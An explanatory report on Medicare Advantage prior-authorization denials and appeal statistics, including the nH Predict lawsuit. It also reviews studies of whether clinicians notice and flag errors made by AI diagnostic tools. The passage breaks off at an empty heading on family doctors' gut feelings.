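KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers. In 2025, they denied 12% of standard, non-urgent requests and overturned 67% of the denials that were appealed. A new federal rule made insurers publish these percentages but not the number of requests or appeals, so the 2025 figures don't fill the gap. Because the earlier analysis covered different insurers and requests, the drop from 80.7% to 67% may not mean that appeals have become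 less successful.

Success rates also vary greatly by service. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) examined requests from June 2024 for admission to three kinds of facility that look after people leaving hospital. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) brings the results together:

| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned |
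|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

The article *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026) reports that the 19 insurers denied about 13,500 of 109,400 requests for care in skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. The insurers received 2,445 appeals and overturned 2,313 of the denials. These figures, too, cover all denials, not only those involving AI.

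UnitedHealth Group, the largest of these insurers, denied about 5,350 of its 41,486 requests (12.9%). It received about 1,030 appeals, 42% of the total, and overturned all but about three of those denials. Nobody appealed the other 4,300 or so. The other insurers together overturned about 91% of the denials appealed to them, so the high success rate isn't limited to UnitedHealth.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* concludes that insurers initially denied some patients medically necessary care, and that the overturn rate raises concerns about the denials nobody appealed. Both conclusions are reasonable, but they don't justify assuming that 95% of the unappealed denials were also wrong.

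### What it means to overturn a denial

An insurer can reverse a denial that was reasonable when it was made. *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings* (Becker's) reports an objection from AHIP, the insurers' trade group, that denials can result from missing documents or an out-of-network provider, and that providers' offices often add the missing information on appeal. Insurers benefit from this explanation, but some providers support it. In *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (HEALTH CARE un-covered), an executive at an Illinois medical practice said that about 60% of the appeals the practice won involved administrative problems such as missing records, not disagreements over whether the care was necessary.

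If a patient needed the nursing home but was denied it because a form was missing, the decision was wrong, and an appeal that supplies the form does what a flag is supposed to do by giving the insurer a fact it lacked. But the denial doesn't show that the insurer's reviewer or software misjudged the information available. The case should be included in a count of how often patients wrongly lose care, but counted separately in a test of the software's reasoning.

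An insurer may also reverse a denial to avoid defending it further. In Medicare Advantage, if the insurer upholds its denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and the plan's official star rating suffers if that reviewer disagrees. As KFF points out, an insurer that expects few appeals might prefer to concede the ones it gets.

Figures from other insurance programmes fit this explanation. In 2025, large insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care, which is for people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. Neither of the other two programmes has automatic independent review. According to KFF, the inspector general has suggested that automatic review leads Medicare Advantage insurers to look more closely at their denials on the first appeal, which would also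 raise the overturn rate. The programmes also differ in their patients and services, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the review.

### Who appeals and who does not

If patients and doctors appeal mainly when they have a strong case, unappealed denials are correct more often than appealed ones. A doctor who knows the coverage rules, for example, may see that a request never met them and decide not to appeal. But if people fail to appeal because they are ill, confused or short of time, unappealed denials could be wrong just as often as appealed ones. They could be wrong even more often if the sickest patients, who most need care, are also the least able to appeal.

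Some evidence suggests that patients' reasons for not appealing have little to do with the merits of the case. Many patients don't know they can appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026). The Medicare Rights Center, a charity that runs a helpline, often hears from people who don't know how to begin or can't wait for care while an appeal goes through. Its article *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* notes that people who appealed a nursing-facility denial waited about six days for a decision, and 17% waited ten days or more. Many patients spend that time in a hospital bed. But people who call a helpline may have more trouble than most, so their accounts can't show how common each reason is.

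The outcome of an appeal also depends on whether the patient has help. The Los Angeles Times describes Amy Smith, a 57-year-old teacher from Kentucky with a rare bile duct cancer, whose insurer refused several times to approve a liver transplant. Her husband thought there was nothing left to try. She won approval with help from a company that uses AI to write appeal letters, and received her new liver in May. If she had given up after the last refusal, her case would have appeared in the statistics as an unappealed or unsuccessful denial, even though she needed the transplant just as much.

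The counts combine appeals by patients and providers, so they may reflect how well a doctor's office is staffed as much as what a patient knows. The Iowa Clinic, a group practice, has about 30 employees working on prior authorisations, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. A small practice may have nobody available to file an appeal.

The appeal rate also varies by insurer. KFF found that in 2024 it ranged from 1.6% of denials at Kaiser Foundation Health Plan to 19.9% at CVS Health. Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors and its insurance arm may settle more disagreements before anyone files an appeal. Kaiser also had the lowest share of appealed denials overturned, at 51%. These differences make it risky to compare insurers by overturn rate alone.

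### The claim that nine in ten nH Predict denials are wrong

In November 2023, the estates of two patients, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) concerns nH Predict, software from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, and predicts how long the patient will need care and when they should go home. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth uses these predictions in place of doctors' judgement to decide when to stop paying, and that it knows the model has a 90% error rate.

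The support for that figure is one sentence in the complaint, which alleges that insurers or judges reverse over 90% of denials. The sentence cites no data and begins "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their clients believe but can't yet prove. The complaint also puts the share of patients who appeal at roughly 0.2%. Both figures can be true only if the 90% refers to appealed denials. The 0.2% comes from a KFF study of individual marketplace insurance, not Medicare Advantage, where the appeal rate has been many times higher.

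If the plaintiffs' figures are correct, then out of 10,000 denials, patients would have appealed 20 and won 18. Nobody would have appealed the other 9,980. The 18 successful appeals are serious for the people involved, but the insurer could still have been right or wrong about almost all of the others.

Even a complete count of wrong denials wouldn't give nH Predict's error rate. The software also makes predictions for patients whose care the insurer never cuts short, and the people who review appeals decide whether the insurer must pay, not whether the prediction was accurate. If the software predicts 16 days of care for a patient who needs 18, the prediction is close, but the insurer is still wrong to refuse to pay for the last two days.

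The inference is nevertheless common. For example, in *The 'unintended consequences' of using AI in health insurance coverage decisions*, Paul interviewed Jude Odu, a healthcare technology expert who once worked for UnitedHealthcare. Odu said the allegation was that nine out of ten of the system's predictions are reversed when patients appeal, and he took this to mean the AI was doing a bad job.

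Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth skilled nursing denials that patients or providers appealed, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. This is good evidence that something was wrong with naviHealth's admission decisions, but it doesn't measure nH Predict's accuracy. The denials were of requests to enter a facility, whereas the lawsuit is about ending payment for patients already receiving care. The figure also doesn't separate the denials the software influenced from the rest, and it too leaves out everyone who didn't appeal.

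UnitedHealth disputes that the software makes coverage decisions, saying in a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* that only medical directors do. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) notes that insurers gave similar assurances, but that it had documented ways their employees may have been pressured to follow the software's recommendations.

Lokken's own case shows that a failed appeal can also mislead. He was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home that July, after about two and a half weeks of physical therapy, although the therapist's notes recorded weakness and reduced mobility. The company rejected his family's appeal. Measuring the software by its overturned denials would therefore count this denial as correct, though whether it was correct is part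 of what the court has to consider.

The lawsuit may reveal more facts. In March 2026, the judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether the software was designed to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The case was still open in September, when UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

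In July, two senators on the subcommittee asked UnitedHealthcare how many notices ending coverage it had sent to patients in skilled nursing facilities since 2023, how many patients had appealed, and what share had won. Those counts would at least concern the kind of decision at issue in the lawsuit. The senators also asked how many patients won an appeal and then received another notice, since a patient may have to win several times to finish one course of treatment.

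The number of unappealed denials that were wrong is still unknown. The inspector general plans to examine a sample of case files on care after a hospital stay, mainly to see how insurers review requests. That sample could provide an estimate if it includes randomly chosen denials that nobody appealed and qualified reviewers decide each one afresh. To test nH Predict, the reviewers would also need to know which patients the software had assessed, what it predicted for them, and whether the insurer's staff had seen the prediction before they decided.

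## Whether clinicians notice that an AI is wrong

When nobody appeals an insurer's denial or flags a screening result, the insurer or screening service doesn't know whether it was wrong. Researchers get around this problem with experiments in which clinicians typically judge a set of cases with advice that appears to come from an AI. The researchers know the right answer to every case and deliberately make some of the advice wrong, so they can count how many errors the clinicians catch.

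Catching an error can mean rejecting one wrong output or noticing that the system has failed. A doctor at the retinal service may correct five wrong all-clears in a morning and treat each as an isolated mistake, without suspecting that the clinic's new camera is causing the software's errors.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking the evidence, can interfere with both abilities. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. The review suggests that chatbots could make the bias more likely, because fluent language can convey more confidence than an answer deserves, but it found no study that tested this directly.

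### An AI that went from 90% accurate to always wrong

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities with recorded heart sounds. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Another 19 were residents, who practise under supervision, and 11 were experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each. The researchers told them that the AI system had been 96% accurate in validation.

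The researchers had edited the recommendations by hand to make them less accurate with each block of ten recordings. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong. The moving picture shown with each sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something had broken.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they answered. The other 24 answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their minds. The accuracy of their first answers, the unassisted baseline, did not change significantly across the four blocks, which suggests that the later recordings were no harder to judge than the earlier ones.

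| Block | AI's accuracy | AI's errors in ten recordings | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81.45% |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 missed abnormality | Above 60%, but below the unassisted baseline |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 missed abnormalities | Above 50%, but below the unassisted baseline |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 missed abnormalities | 58.33%, below the unassisted baseline |

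Schlicker and colleagues offer two standards for successful oversight. A person and an AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the first block, oversight failed the first standard because participants would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation. In the other three blocks, it failed the second because they would have done better without the AI.

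The last block shows that people can reject an AI's wrong recommendations without noticing that it has become less reliable. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so participants were right exactly when they rejected its recommendation. With an accuracy of 58%, the average participant rejected about six of the last ten recommendations. That is only slightly more than the five expected from tossing a coin, but it is a lot of disagreement with a system that is supposed to be 96% accurate. Even so, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly whether anything about it had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline.

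Counting disagreements would have revealed more than the participants reported. In the first block, the AI was correct on nine of ten recordings, and the participants averaged 8.1. If every participant caught the AI's one error, they must also have rejected about 1.9 correct recommendations each, on average. They therefore disagreed with the AI on at most 2.9 of ten recordings, compared with 5.8 in the last block. Across all 48 participants, the total would have at least doubled, from no more than 137 to 280.

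If every disagreement had counted as a flag, at most 35% of the flags in the first block would have been for actual errors, compared with all of the flags in the last block. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases at once, may be better placed to detect malfunctions than physicians treating patients under time pressure.

The experiment was small and artificial. The participants judged isolated sounds without seeing a patient, and almost half had no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the later ones. In the last block, we can't separate the effect of the wrong recommendations from that of the mismatched pictures. Real failures are often subtler than a fall to 0%, and a doctor busy with other work would probably find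 them harder to notice.

### Why a doctor may blame herself

The participants who answered first became less confident in their unassisted answers as the experiment went on, even though those answers were no less accurate. Their confidence had dropped significantly by the third block, but trust in the AI only by the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to question their own judgement before they questioned the AI. The difference was mainly in timing. By the last block, confidence after seeing the recommendation had fallen from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, and trust in the AI from 3.40 to 3.03.

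It can be quite reasonable for a doctor to blame herself. Suppose that she is right in a share h of cases, the AI is right in a share r, and their errors are independent. With two possible answers, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, so the rate of disagreement is

d = h(1−r) + (1−h)r.

The formula gives the same result if we swap h and r, so a doctor who knows only how often she and the AI disagree can't tell which of them has become worse.

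Suppose the clinician is right 80% of the time. She and the AI disagree in 26% of cases when the AI is 90% accurate, and in 44% when its accuracy falls to 60%. If she still believes that the AI is 96% accurate, she can explain the increase only by lowering her estimate of her own accuracy. By the formula, that estimate should drop from about 76% to about 57%, barely better than chance, even though her actual accuracy is still 80%.

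A doctor who loses confidence in her own judgement can end up flagging fewer results. She flags a result when she thinks the AI may be wrong, so if she blames each disagreement on her own poor hearing, she has nothing to report. As the AI makes more errors, she sees more disagreements and trusts her judgement less, so flags could become rarer as errors become more common.

A clinician who disagrees with an AI needs outside information, such as a colleague's opinion or the confirmed diagnosis, to work out which of them is wrong. Describing the AI more sceptically might also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 university students to imagine that they were clinicians and classify tissue samples with an AI's help. Students told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than students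 told that it was right 80% of the time. But in another of their experiments, people who used the AI after a warning about possible errors still made more mistakes than people who worked without it.

### Physicians who saw the outcome of every decision

Participants in the heart-sound experiment rated each recording and moved on to the next. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed physicians what happened to each patient, which should make a faulty system easier to spot.

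Physicians recruited through an online platform treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and learned at once whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. In a second experiment with other physicians, the drug didn't work at all.

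| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians in the analysis | 105 | 118 |
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating of the drug for "highly sensitive" patients (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
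| Average rating of the drug for "low sensitivity" patients (0 to 100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Because some patients in each group recovered and others didn't, the physicians could only discover that the labels were wrong by noticing a pattern across patients. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the "low sensitivity" patients, and about 70% recovered in both groups. The physicians' rating for the "low sensitivity" patients was almost exactly right, but they wrongly believed that the drug did more for the "highly sensitive" patients. After all 60 patients, they still rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5.

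In the first experiment, the physicians left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they learned little about how such patients fared without the drug. Vinas and colleagues connect this with confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence where it is likely to support what one already believes. A clinic can create the same gap in its evidence if it never examines patients after an all-clear.

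In the second experiment, the physicians were wrong about the drug as well as the labels. They rated a useless drug 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other because many patients recovered after taking it, and the physicians gave too little weight to those who recovered without it. A clinician who makes this mistake won't flag the AI, because the patients seem to be doing well.

The physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and doctors learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI could have been sensible in these conditions. This justifies the treatment decisions better than the ratings, because the physicians had seen enough recoveries to make a better estimate. The results match those of the researchers' earlier study of the general public, so medical training does not seem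 to have protected the physicians.

### Planted errors in single cases

Other experiments test only whether clinicians reject individual wrong outputs. *Augmentation or erosion* describes the one with the largest effect, a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and rated how suspicious each one looked, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

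| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of these mammograms correctly. The images in front of them contained all the information they needed.

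Training in AI may not be enough to prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a chatbot's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians and left the recommendations unaltered for the rest. About 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

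Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Only half of the cases contained an error, so the effect in those cases was probably larger. But both groups had access to the chatbot, so the trial doesn't show that physicians with bad advice did worse than they would have done alone. Some of the gap may be due to the good advice the other group received.

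A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians with similar training. They used ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating of how likely the recommendation was to be accurate. The ratings averaged the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. Physicians seem to catch more errors when they are shown which recommendations to doubt, but in this trial much of that guidance came from other AI systems, which would rate a wrong recommendation as likely to be accurate if they made the same mistake as the chatbot.

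Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians written cases with predictions from AI models, some of which were systematically biased. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* reports a resulting 11.3% fall in diagnostic accuracy. Jabbour and colleagues also tested whether explaining the AI's predictions helped. Vicente and Matute cite their study in a review of research on explanations, in which some studies found a benefit and others found that explanations did not reduce overreliance or even increased it. They also cite a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

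Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies to messages from primary care patients. Schlicker and colleagues cite this study and their own results as reasons to doubt that physicians can reliably detect and correct wrong outputs. Drafts carry a particular risk because a doctor can send one unchanged without working out what she would have written.

Planted errors let researchers measure the sensitivity of clinicians' doubts, but not how often clinicians would catch errors at work. The AI was wrong in half of the altered chatbot cases and in 12 of 40 mammograms. If an AI is wrong in one case out of a hundred, a clinician may go weeks without seeing an error and stop looking. Planted errors can also be too obvious. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians received deliberately dangerous recommendations. The paper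 notes that such extreme cases give only a lower bound on how often people follow bad advice. Borderline errors could mislead more people.

These experiments may understate how well clinicians notice AI errors. Most randomised studies of chatbots as diagnostic aids have used written cases or structured tasks, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes. A clinician reading a written case cannot ask the patient about blood thinners or notice that she looks grey. The experiments therefore test whether clinicians can judge the same evidence better than the AI, and leave out the information the AI lacks, which is what makes some flags valuable.

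The participants also had to commit to an answer. A radiologist who is unsure about a mammogram may accept the AI's rating because she isn't confident enough to replace it, but she might well have asked a colleague to review it if she'd had that option. The rate of overrides in experiments may therefore understate how often clinicians would flag.

The language models in these trials, GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.1, are out of date. Their age matters less for the size of the effect than for what clinicians will face in future, because the researchers planted the errors themselves. A newer model's own mistakes may be rarer and harder to recognise than the planted ones, and its explanations may be more convincing.

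### Clinicians who resisted errors that laypeople accepted

The best evidence in clinicians' favour comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), by Xu, Hu and colleagues at MIT, Columbia University and other institutions. They ran one experiment with 623 laypeople and another with 153 primary care doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

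The laypeople looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each one was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. For every participant, the AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. With its help, their accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. But they gained only when the AI was right, and how much they gained or lost depended on what accompanied its answer:

| What participants saw with the AI's answer | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
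|---|---|---|
| Only how confident the AI was | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| A heat map of the areas that influenced the answer | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| A written explanation by a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanations came from GPT-4V, another OpenAI model that is now outdated. They made both right and wrong answers more persuasive. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless but unusual mole for a melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. Asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, so the argument would sound plausible to someone who couldn't tell how much it matters.

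Laypeople benefited overall because the AI was right about five photographs in six. If the gains and losses in the last row stayed the same, they would cancel out at an AI accuracy of about 61%, and below that the AI would do more harm than good. A patient who receives a fluent explanation with a wrong result may therefore be less likely to flag it, though judging photographs of strangers' moles is quite different from doubting one's own result.

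The doctors had the harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions. With the AI, the share of their first choices that were correct rose by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever kind of explanation they saw. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports Xu's view that this is because a clinician checks the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while a layperson may use the explanation to form an opinion.

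This result is weaker than it looks because, without the AI, the doctors' first choice was correct in only 11.5% of cases, which left little room for their accuracy to fall. A doctor who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI has accepted a wrong output, but her accuracy doesn't change, so she appears to have resisted it. The radiologists in the mammogram study were right about 80% of the time when the suggestions were correct, so any tendency to follow wrong suggestions could show clearly as a drop in accuracy.

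A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task as the doctors is more informative. The students relied more on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues also found a higher proportion of "deferential" participants, who were correct only when the AI was correct, among the students. This measure partly reflects skill, since someone who can't recognise a condition will get it wrong with or without bad advice. Still, together with the mammogram results, the comparison makes it likely that experience in the relevant field helps clinicians reject wrong outputs. The doctors and laypeople also did better than the AI on some photographs with atypical signs or unexpected features, the kind of cases where a flag might be useful.

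None of this shows that doctors can notice when an AI becomes less accurate, because the AI in both skin experiments was about as accurate at the end as at the beginning.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Designers often suggest that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This should protect them from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Xu and colleagues compared participants who judged first with participants who saw the AI's answer first, and they recommend judging first. Among doctors who received written explanations, seeing the AI's answer first raised the proportion who were deferential by 19 percentage points. Among laypeople, the average rise was 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

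However, seeing the AI's answer first made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group after two rounds of decisions. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, says that clinicians were noticeably more likely to defer to the AI when they saw its answer first. The abstract of the published paper, in Stanford University's *All Publications*, says only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", a claim that fits the evidence better.

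Judging first did not help in the heart-sound experiment either, where the two groups performed about equally well overall. In the last block, participants who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's recommendation first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite, but the difference was little more than one recording in ten, with 24 people in each group, which is too little evidence to conclude that judging first does harm.

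The people who judged first did worse after seeing the AI's recommendation than before. Every recommendation in that block was wrong, so whenever they switched to the AI's answer, they gave up a correct one. Forming an independent opinion evidently helped only if they also trusted it when the AI disagreed.

Recording a clinician's opinion before she sees the AI's result could be useful even if she then abandons it. If a doctor hears a murmur but changes her answer after the AI reports "normal", the final record shows agreement. If the hospital has kept her first answer, it also has evidence of a disagreement she never flagged.

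## When clinicians raise a concern in practice, and when they stay silent

Outside an experiment, someone has to re-examine each disputed case to find out whether the clinician or the AI was right. Few studies do this. Three recent ones looked at radiologists who could consult an AI's result while writing their reports, and how often the radiologists were right when they disagreed with the AI varied widely.

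*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) examined brain scans from 67 Moscow hospitals and clinics for bleeding. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) examined X-rays from a Budapest hospital for fractures. Each fracture counted as one case, as did each X-ray without a fracture. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) examined chest scans from Massachusetts General Hospital for nodules, small spots that may be early cancers.

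| | Brain bleeds, Moscow | Fractures, Budapest | Lung nodules, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3,409 | 1,143 | 650 |
| Radiologist and AI disagreed | 354 (10%) | 144 (13%) | 546 (84%) |
| Radiologist was right | 338 (95%) | 68 (47%) | 544 (over 99%) |

The last row for Moscow and Budapest follows from the error counts. In Budapest, the AI made 68 errors and the radiologists made 76. The total of 144 equals the number of disagreements, so the two were never wrong about the same case. The Moscow figures add up in the same way.

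The Budapest radiologists were right in slightly less than half of their disagreements with the AI, so reporting their own readings produced eight more errors than reporting the AI's would have. But the disagreements would have made excellent flags for review. The AI was wrong in 6% of all cases and in 47% of the disputed ones, and a reliable reviewer who checked only the 144 disputed cases would have found every error that the AI or the radiologists made.

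In Moscow, the AI reported a bleed that the radiologist did not in 305 scans. The radiologists were usually right, but 12 of those bleeds were real. Khoruzhaya and colleagues suggest that radiologists recheck the AI's positive results, possibly at the end of a shift to avoid interrupting urgent work.

The Moscow result probably overstates how well the radiologists did. The experts who settled each case could see both the AI's result and the radiologist's report, so they may have favoured a colleague's reading or overlooked a bleed that both the AI and the radiologist had missed. In Boston, one of the paper's authors, a radiologist, judged the disputed scans alone and could see both readings. The paper generally counts a solid nodule as important if it measures at least 6 mm, but two of its examples of important nodules that the AI missed measure 4 mm and 2 mm.

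Even if the Boston figures are right, disagreement there was little help in choosing which scans to review, because a reviewer would have had to reread five in six. With that much disagreement, the hospital should investigate the software instead of the individual scans.

A radiologist's report isn't always a reliable standard for judging an AI's findings. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* describes 11 X-rays on which an AI had marked a rib fracture that the report didn't mention. More detailed scans confirmed seven of the fractures. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often reports miss fractures that the AI detects.

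None of these disagreements was a flag. Radiologists in Moscow and Budapest could ignore the AI, and some may have contradicted a result without opening it. They also read every image themselves, which selective review is supposed to make unnecessary. If a service stopped paying for those readings, it would also stop finding these disagreements.

### Why dismissed alerts are a poor substitute for flags

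Hospitals have far more records of clinicians dismissing computer alerts than of clinicians flagging errors. Many dismissals involve no judgement about the patient, so a dismissal doesn't necessarily mean the clinician thought the computer was wrong. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in 2023, and attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model's failures.

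Dismissing alerts can also have a high success rate without requiring any skill. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested a newer version of the model and found about 24 false alerts for every true one. At that rate, 40 of every 1,000 alerts would be true. A doctor who dismissed all 1,000 without reading them would be right 960 times but would ignore 40 patients with sepsis. Her dismissals would multiply the odds of an AI error by one, in the terms used earlier for flags, which means they would give no information about which alerts were false.

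To judge whether a dismissal was appropriate, an auditor has to review the patient's record and consider what the clinician could have known at the time. Such audits of clinical AI are scarce. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* lists override rates of roughly 15% to 23% for several products that detect brain bleeds, but not how many of those overrides corrected an error. Emergency triage has the same gap. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* describes software that recommends how urgently a patient needs care and lets the nurse choose a different level, but counting how often nurses do so wouldn't show whether they were right.

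Dismissals also can flag only false alarms, because a case the AI misses produces no alert to dismiss. The original Epic model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. A nurse who thinks one of these patients looks ill has to raise the concern unprompted.

### Nurses who worry before the numbers change

Many hospitals already let nurses call for urgent help because they are worried about a patient, even if the patient's pulse, blood pressure and other measurements look acceptable. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) note in *When Nurses Worry* that early-warning tools often include worry as a criterion to allow this. An earlier review, *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, found that nurses frequently described worry before vital signs changed. However, all its evidence was retrospective, and people may remember a worry better if the patient later became very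 ill.

In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses on four Mayo Clinic wards recorded their worry about each patient before the outcome was known. They scored each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and again if their view changed. A score of 2 or more meant the nurse thought the patient was getting worse. The researchers collected scores for 31,159 patient-shifts.

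The nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations. Three reviewers, who didn't know the scores, examined the records of each, and at least two of them confirmed a deterioration in 380 cases (77%). The share was 68% for nurses in their first year and 79% for the rest.

The predictive value is much lower if the outcome is a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. On an average day, 0.15% of patients needed one, compared with 2.6% after a score of 3 or 4 and 5.8% after a score of 4. A score of 3 or 4 multiplied the odds of a transfer by nearly 18, but transfers are so rare that about 97% of these worries weren't followed by one. Some of those patients may have avoided intensive care because the nurse raised the alarm.

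The study can't say how many deteriorations the nurses missed, because the reviewers examined only the cases that nurses had picked out.

Nurses also reveal concern without announcing it, because they check a worrying patient more often. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, used this to predict death or cardiac arrest at least 12 hours ahead among intensive care patients. They compared a standard points score based on vital signs with a model based on how often staff recorded observations, and with a model that used both:

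| Information used | Share of deteriorating patients identified | Predictive value of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 24% | 12% |
| Frequency of observations | 23% | 19% |
| Both | 28% | 26% |

Frequent observations may also reflect a doctor's orders or a hospital's rules for very sick patients, so they aren't a pure measure of worry. Still, Wan and colleagues cite a randomised trial of CONCERN, a warning system based partly on nurses' charting patterns. Patients on wards that used it had a 35.6% lower risk of death than patients on other wards, although staff training and the display's design may have contributed.

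### Family doctors' gut feelings about cancer

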